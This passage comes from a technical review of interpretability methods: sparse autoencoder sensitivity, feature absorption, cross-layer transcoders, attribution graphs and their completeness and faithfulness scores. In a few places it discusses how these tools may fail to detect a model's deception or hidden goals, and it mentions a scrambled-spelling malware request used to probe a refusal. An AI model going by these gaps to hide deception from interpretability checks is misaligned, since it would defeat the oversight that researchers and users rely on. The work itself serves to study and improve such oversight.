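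Some of the low sensitivity may also come from labels that are too broad. If a feature responds only to certain kinds of writing about the brain, the label "brain sciences" covers too much, and the feature isn't failing when it doesn't fire on the rest. Tian, Tian and Hu avoided this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) by not using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones and counted how many of those also activated the feature.

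Most features did well on this test. Of the features tested from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, looked at 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate their feature and found 79 per cent indistinguishable from the originals. The figure was 83 per cent for passages that did activate the feature, so poor imitations explain few of the failures.

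Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The true averages could be lower or higher, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that depended on longer context. This excluded 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, including the rare ones that matter most to Olah's argument.

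### Splitting and absorption

Features often split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Splitting need not leave gaps. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", and together the two detect the letter well.

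Absorption leaves gaps. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions, both equally strong on the token "short". A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct the activation on that token.

If the dictionary's "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the token on its own with a lower sparsity penalty, just as one "red circle" feature has a lower penalty than "red" and "circle" together. The "short" feature has absorbed the first letter, so the "starts with S" feature stays at zero on "short", although it is still active on "snake" and "sand". Penalising the number of active features instead of their strength doesn't prevent this, because one active feature still has a lower penalty than two.

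Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When they let the second feature occur only with the first, the SAE's version of the first went silent whenever the second was present. In effect, it came to mean "the first without the second", just as a general feature can come to mean "starts with S but isn't 'short'". The two are then never active together, which also satisfies Dorrell's condition that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is.

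They also found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to fire on tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. To find the direction the model used for the first letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations. The "short" feature aligned with the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature did, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing only the part of it that lay outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

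Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, hundreds in all, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The measure used probably undercounts it. It requires the main feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to account for most of the effect, so it misses cases where several features jointly produce the effect. It also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token. First letters are also unusually easy to check. Nobody has a similar list of correct answers for a concept such as deception, so an inactive deception feature is weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive.

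Newer designs are meant to learn both general and specific features. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy and uses Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task to measure splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct each activation at several dictionary sizes, so that the smaller dictionaries keep the general features. But Tian and colleagues found that the features of Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as the dictionary grew.

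It's also hard to tell whether a change to a sparse autoencoder's design has improved it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished differences between variants from differences between training runs, and four of those measured reconstruction.

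### When too few features are active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of features active per token, and that choosing a different number makes the features themselves wrong. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice that trades better reconstruction against simpler explanations.

One experiment used artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 11 active features at a time recovered the correct ones. An SAE limited to 5 had to leave out about half of the features present in a typical activation. It reduced the resulting error by mixing into each feature a little of the others that tended to occur with it, which affected every feature it learned. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features that was also limited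 to 5 at a time. When the limit is too low, training therefore leads away from the correct features, and choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error means choosing the wrong one.

A feature can also include a negative amount of a concept that seldom occurs with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a French poetry feature that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". With 18 active features, the SAE also mixed some features, but many were still correct. Starting with too many active features and reducing the number during training still led to the right features, while starting with too few did lasting damage.

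Nobody knows how many features should be active per token in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate about 200 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. With far fewer than 200 active, the dictionary's directions overlapped more, which suggests that features were mixed together, and small groups of features were worse at recognising labelled concepts. The overlap measure is better at ruling out low numbers than at finding the best one, and a single number may not suit every feature. With 750 active, some features seemed cleaner and others more mixed. Shi and colleagues raise the related problem that a fixed number gives every activation the same number of features, even if some activations contain more structure than others.

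Features also seem to have fewer gaps when more of them can be active on each token. Tian and colleagues measured higher sensitivity in less sparse dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues measured less absorption. However, more active features make the explanation of every token longer.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave in its error

A dictionary would omit some concepts even with perfect training. Dorrell works out which concepts it can leave in its reconstruction error when its loss is at a minimum. At that point, no small change to an existing feature can lower the loss, so slightly adjusting a feature to capture part of a missing concept must increase the sparsity penalty by at least as much as it improves reconstruction.

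The simplest case is a missing concept that occurs independently of an existing feature. Let p be the share of tokens on which the concept is present, a its strength on those tokens, and c the cosine similarity between its direction and the feature's. Raising the feature's strength slightly whenever the concept is present improves the reconstruction in proportion to c × a² × p(1 − p). The factor 1 − p appears because the dictionary's constant offset already accounts for the concept's average. The sparsity cost rises in proportion to λ × a × p. With λ scaled as in Dorrell's paper, the concept can stay in the error if

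c ≤ λ / (a(1 − p))

For a concept with a strength of 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.10. A stronger penalty or a weaker concept raises the limit, so the dictionary can omit concepts that overlap more with its features. Making a rare concept rarer hardly changes the limit, because the gain and the penalty shrink together.

The result is different when one concept includes another. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador". The "dog" feature is active whenever a labrador appears, so training can raise or lower its strength on labradors without making it active anywhere new. Unless the two directions are aligned in one exact way, some adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. The "dog" feature therefore has to absorb some of the "labrador" direction, however little the two overlap. Because a missing concept can distort a learned feature,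 looking for it only in the error isn't enough.

These conditions apply to an ideal dictionary, but a dictionary can meet them without being optimal. Dorrell tested the related condition on pairs of features with a published SAE for GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 3,700 features on text like the SAE's training data, but several kinds on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature that fired on French loan words in English text also fired across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical feature fired. A dictionary that meets the condition on text like its training data may therefore still describe other text badly.

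Dorrell's analysis is also relevant to Olah's estimate. An extra feature can lower the loss whenever the error on any token is longer than λ, however rare that token is. A large enough dictionary could therefore have a feature for a single San Francisco coffee shop. But with no limit on size, a dictionary with one feature for every data point would also be optimal. The new features in a larger dictionary may be ones that the smaller dictionary missed or finer divisions that the network doesn't use.

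## How much of an answer a feature circuit accounts for

The losses described so far occur at one point in a network. But a language model computes each token of its answer through many layers, so explaining the answer requires connecting features across all of them, and a gap in one layer can hide the cause of what happens in the next. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, proposed a way to draw these connections and measure how much of an answer they cover. The paper applied the method to 18L, an 18-layer research model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

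### A dictionary that spans the layers

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, whereas a CLT imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. For layer 3, the equations are

f₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3 and f₃ lists the strengths of that layer's features. The matrix D₁₃ holds what each feature of layer 1 adds to the output of layer 3, and the sum ŷ₃ approximates y₃, the output of the real MLP. Training minimises

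loss = sum over layers of ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖d‖ × f)

where f is a feature's strength, ‖d‖ is the combined length of everything it writes and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A very strong feature therefore costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, and training has less reason to shrink it.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the explanation by letting each feature write to many layers. Models often amplify the same concept in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer shows every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may go through the steps that a CLT skips. A CLT also needs many more output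 matrices than per-layer transcoders, 666 rather than 36 for a model with 36 layers.

The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error, the error as a share of the size of the MLP outputs, was about 11.5 per cent. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, but its error was higher, at 21.7 per cent.

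### Running the replacement model

An error of 11.5 per cent is enough to change many of the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, in which the CLT's approximations replace all the MLP outputs at once while attention runs as usual. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts.

The researchers sampled these prompts from a public collection and kept only those where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80 per cent, to filter out "boring" tokens. The test is harder without the confident predictions, because a small error seldom changes them, but probably easier without the wrong ones, because models tend to be less sure of those. The 50 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the two models would agree on ordinary text.

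The disagreement is large partly because errors compound. The error in layer 1 changes the stream, which is the input to layer 2's features, so some of them fall below their thresholds and others rise above them, adding a second error. The CLT was also trained only on the original model's activations, so its training applies less the further the stream drifts from them. One bad step can be enough to change the answer.

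To study a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local replacement model, which they build afresh for each prompt. They start from the replacement model and make three changes:

- They fix every attention weight at the value it had when the original model read the prompt.
- They fix the divisors in the model's rescaling steps in the same way.
- At every layer and token, they add the reconstruction error back to the CLT's output.

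The local replacement model is now built to give exactly the original model's output on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. The changes make the interactions between features linear, because the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same method to diffusion models, which generate images.

### The attribution graph

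An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The second factor adds up every linear route from what s writes to what t reads, including routes through the fixed attention. If a feature with a strength of 2 has a weight of 0.3 to a later feature, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's score. If a second feature contributes 0.5 and an error node 0.1, the score is 1.2, and the later feature is active if its threshold is lower. A feature's incoming edges always add up to its score, so the graph accounts for the whole score, though part of it may come from error nodes.

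For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes, which the graph doesn't explain.

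An error node has edges leading out of it but none leading in, so anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop there. They can see that something influenced the answer, but not what it was or where it came from. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the features behind the refusal. The CLT can be expected to reconstruct such a prompt poorly because it is unlike most of the text the CLT learned from, but unusual prompts are often the ones people most want to understand.

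### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, researchers first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the incoming weights of each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains the direct effects, the second the effects that pass through one other node, and so on. Each entry of B is therefore the influence of one node on another along all paths.

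The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the exact formula, in which the output itself has a weight of 1.

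Consider a graph with one feature. The output takes 0.9 of its input from the feature and 0.1 from an error node. The feature takes 0.7 of its input from the prompt and 0.3 from another error node. The only path from the prompt to the output goes through the feature, so

replacement = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The errors supply the remaining 0.37, of which 0.1 reaches the output directly and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 goes through the feature. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9:

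completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9) = 1.53 / 1.9, or about 0.81

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts all of the 0.9 that the output receives from the feature, even though part of the feature's own input comes from errors. The replacement score multiplies the explained fractions along a path, so it falls as paths get longer. If features explain 0.9 of the input at every step, the score is 0.81 for a two-step path and 0.59 for a five-step path.

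The scores for one real prompt are close to those of this small graph. On "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths would explain the lower score. In a pair of graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output took 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 for the CLT and 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to their replacement scores. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

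Replacement and completeness scores count the size of each influence but not whether it is positive or negative, which can hide how much an error matters. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that features explain 61 per cent of the answer. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. Its total input is 2, and removing the error node would halve it. If signs are ignored, however, the error is only 1 of 10 units, so the completeness score counts the feature's input as 90 per cent explained.

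### What pruning costs

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before studying it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence. They then prune the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, with a threshold of 98 per cent. This typically leaves about 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges.

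Anything that pruning removes counts as error from then on, so the cost appears in the scores. For a prompt about another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness at four thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

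Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 17 points. A reader could recover this loss by putting the removed features back, but could not recover the dictionary's own errors this way.

Researchers can also get a small graph by training a sparser dictionary. Combining this with pruning works best, according to a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. They recommend training a dictionary with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. A person reading the graph therefore sees a small selection of features from a set that was already incomplete.

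### Scores on open models

Other groups have since trained CLTs for models that anyone can download. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance trained several kinds of CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base and scored the resulting graphs on 100 prompts.

| Model | Error in MLP outputs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
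| 18L (scores for one prompt) | 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30% | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27–32% | 0.89–0.90 | 0.58–0.62 |

The rows are hard to compare because the prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts where the next token was rare, hadn't appeared earlier and wasn't too easy for the model to predict. This excludes cases where the model copies an earlier word, which would probably score higher because there is a direct path from that word to the output. An example graph from *CLT-Forge*, for the much simpler prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

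In the work on Qwen, the error varied greatly between layers even on the same prompts. With ten active features in each layer, the CLT left 5 to 12 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4 per cent in the last. The location of the largest gap is unfortunate because Ameisen and colleagues found that the more abstract features are common in the middle layers, while features in early layers tend to respond to particular tokens and those in late layers tend to promote particular tokens.

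Zhuo and colleagues improved the CLT's results slightly by letting it divide a fixed total of 360 active features among the 36 layers as each token required. The unexplained variance fell from 27.6 to 27.1 per cent, and the replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Larger dictionaries also helped, but each doubling of the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by only about 11 per cent of its value. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features, though the researchers measured the trend only over a fourfold range.

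A lower error doesn't always mean a higher replacement score. One of the CLTs for Qwen had the highest error, 32.2 per cent, but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths through the graph. The researchers on Neuronpedia fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In another test, they added a linear connection from each transcoder's input to its output. This reduced the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score, perhaps because the connection also passed on errors from earlier layers.

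The scores can be high even if nobody understands the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph built from all of a model's original neurons would have a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing would be missing from it. That graph would explain no more than the neurons themselves, like the dictionary of single neurons in the first section. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features and some evidence that people can interpret them.

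Shabalin and Piotrowski also question how much of a graph's coverage is due to the dictionary. In 13 open sets of transcoders, they found that roughly half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons of the original model. When they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and corrected the result with a trained linear map, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the MLP outputs were much less accurate. However, graphs made from these neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders. Transcoders were also better at representing narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, which hardly any single neuron picked out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made from neurons gave results similar to those of one of Anthropic's case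 studies with a CLT.

### Why attention went where it did

A graph can score well and still leave out the most important step, because both scores treat attention as fixed. Attention consists of many units called heads, each with its own weights for the earlier tokens. An attribution graph includes what the heads copied, but not why they copied it from one token instead of another.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the graph is almost useless. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model added "Sally". The graph correctly shows features on the earlier "Sally" token leading directly to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't show how the model picked that token, which is the interesting part. Older methods explained more here, since research on small models had already found the likely mechanism,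 in which certain attention heads look for a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

A multiple-choice question causes the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this step. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score it gives an earlier token k from the current token q is

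score = x_q · (W x_k)

where x_q and x_k are the two residual streams and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If a dictionary writes each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. A feature with strength a and direction v on the current token, together with a feature with strength b and direction u on the earlier one, contributes

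a × b × (v · W u)

With 100 active features on each token there are 10,000 such pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. With a CLT, two features can be many layers apart, and information can travel between them through any chain of heads. If each layer has 12 heads, and information can go through one of them or bypass them all, there are more than 370,000 routes through five layers, not counting the different tokens it might pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream of every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge can involve a chain of heads. But SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

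For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to a name on the earlier token, specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the calculation of where to attend in a selected 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens on which "correct answer" features were active. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

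This still doesn't explain how the model produced the date. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend on features for the end of the war, both on "1945" and in the question, but error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens. Another limitation is that the weight a head gives each token also depends on its scores for the other tokens. A full explanation would have to say why the head didn't attend to those tokens, and researchers must still look for the reasons by hand.

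Other researchers have tried to make attention sparse. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. It combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model to recover the circuit that repeats a word when its earlier context reappears. By 2026, Neuronpedia offered a public tool that uses Lorsa and traces where attention comes from. But *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

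Another approach is to retrain the model to use fewer attention connections, so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes doing this with GPT-2. Accounting for 90 per cent of the effect that attention carried between features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the original. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

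### Features that matter because they are inactive

Attribution graphs contain only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default when it talks to a user. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and so have no node in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

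The researchers found this circuit by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one of the two prompts. They could then add the missing features to the graph. This works if someone knows which comparison to make. Otherwise, they would have to search through the CLT's tens of millions of inactive features, nearly all of them irrelevant to the answer.

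Neither score reflects the omission. If suppression keeps a feature at zero, the feature has no node in the graph, so the scores can't count its inputs as missing. A graph can therefore appear complete even if it leaves out the decisive step.

### What a person learns from a graph

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at once. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group related features by hand into what they call supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word begins with D, so the three become one box in the diagram. The team tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none that worked for every case.

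Grouping and labelling features depends on human judgement and loses information. The features are often narrower than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so describing how the model comes to write "during" would mean combining different features for different prompts. Labels can also be wrong. Even for simple addition, where the researchers could check a feature on every possible sum, they had mislabelled some features when they judged them from text examples alone.

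The finished diagrams also leave out features that Ameisen and colleagues consider necessary but dull, such as one indicating that the prompt is about mathematics. The researchers deliberately didn't measure how much of the answer a finished diagram covers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that Neuronpedia's version of the two scores can do this by counting only the features that someone has put into a group and treating everything else as unexplained. This comes closer to measuring what a person has understood, if the groups and their labels are right.

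The best-known figure for human understanding is informal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they said this was hard to quantify precisely. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results, so another group with different prompts or standards might get a very different share. The figure also measures the share of prompts rather than the share of the model's computation, and Lindsey and colleagues wrote that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

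One of those cases shows how much can remain unexplained. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". It also shows a path from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, and the published diagram simplifies both. The researchers on Neuronpedia call such graphs "execution traces" because they record the steps behind one answer and don't directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general. They also reported that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits at all.

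When a search finds nothing, it can be hard to tell whether the model lacks the computation or the dictionary lacks a feature for it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Features for the planned word appeared in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned with a word for which the CLT had no feature. The same doubt applies to using the method to check a model for hidden goals or deception. Lindsey and colleagues thought it quite likely that the method would miss the computation that mattered, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

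## Whether the replacement works the way the network does

An attribution graph can account for every part of an answer and still describe steps that the network never took. Two mechanisms can give the same answers until someone changes an intermediate step. For example, looking up a sum in a printed table gives the same result as adding the digits and carrying.

Researchers test feature dictionaries by changing something partway through the computation and checking whether the replacement model responds as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent of this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. They compare a local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away.

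### What happens when researchers change a feature

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's strength, calculate how this changes the feature's contribution to the MLP outputs, and put the altered outputs into the original model over a range of layers. They keep attention fixed. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, the prediction that weakening A weakens B can hardly fail, because the edge comes from the same fixed weights that carry the change. The real test is whether the features that depend on B, and the model's output, then change as the graph predicts.

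In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others work out the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, which ends in the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The paths were separate, as in the graph, but the graph wasn't enough to predict the exact answer.

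Case studies like this are lenient tests. The researchers usually changed several features together, often had to set them to negative multiples of their original strength to change the answer, and typically used the range of layers with the largest effect.

They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in the graph in turn, recorded how much the later features changed, and compared this with the influence the graph had predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and would be 1 if the graph had put all the effects in the right order, was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter most to which others. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the effects, and the comparison didn't account for whether a feature became stronger or weaker, because influence in these graphs has no sign.

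A harder test is to make the same change in both models and compare everything that follows. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement's change had the best possible length, a cosine of 0.8 would leave 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, of the squared change unexplained, so most of the error comes from the difference in direction.

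The local replacement model agreed less with the original model at each further layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its length could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model fixes the divisors in the rescaling steps, whereas the original recalculates them. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but here they were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on length. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems. A graph is therefore much more reliable over one or two steps than over a chain through many layers.

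### How a cross-layer feature can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can shorten a chain of computation too much. In the Zagreb and Copenhagen analogy, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthening each other through later layers. The CLT's graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

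*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this with a network whose steps are known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network has four inputs, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

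g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If a and b are the same, e and f are both 0. The same goes for c, d, g and h, so i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. In the CLT's circuit, the inputs connect directly to i. In the real network, i depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting that connection makes the answer wrong. Replacement and completeness scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is no reconstruction error.

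The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of a feature's outputs, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. Giving an active feature more outputs therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature later.

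The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer transcoders' graphs the influence built up evenly across layers. The two Gemma dictionaries came from different groups, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast between them.

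One reader of a LessWrong post about the work wanted to see the CLT give wrong answers on inputs other than the original 16, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. That difference matters in itself to anyone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or looked it up. Another reader had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a penalty that adds up the lengths layer by layer, which should remove the discount for writing to many layers. This barely changed the distribution of active features across layers, so the discount may not be the whole explanation.

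Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with a circuit that researchers had partly worked out in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. The CLT's most influential features were relevant, but several worked differently from those neurons. One promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14. Several such narrow features could together produce the right behaviour, but a reader of this graph wouldn't see the single comparison that each neuron makes.

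### A transcoder that memorises what the network did not

A transcoder that imitates only one layer has less freedom to work differently from the network, because it has to match the network after every step. Similarly, two methods of sorting a row of cards must be nearly the same if they leave the cards in the same order after every move. Olah (2025) shows in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that such a transcoder can still work differently from the network.

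The network in his example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A faithful transcoder would have two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. Transcoders find this solution easily when the training data are random. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again. The network treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

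p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

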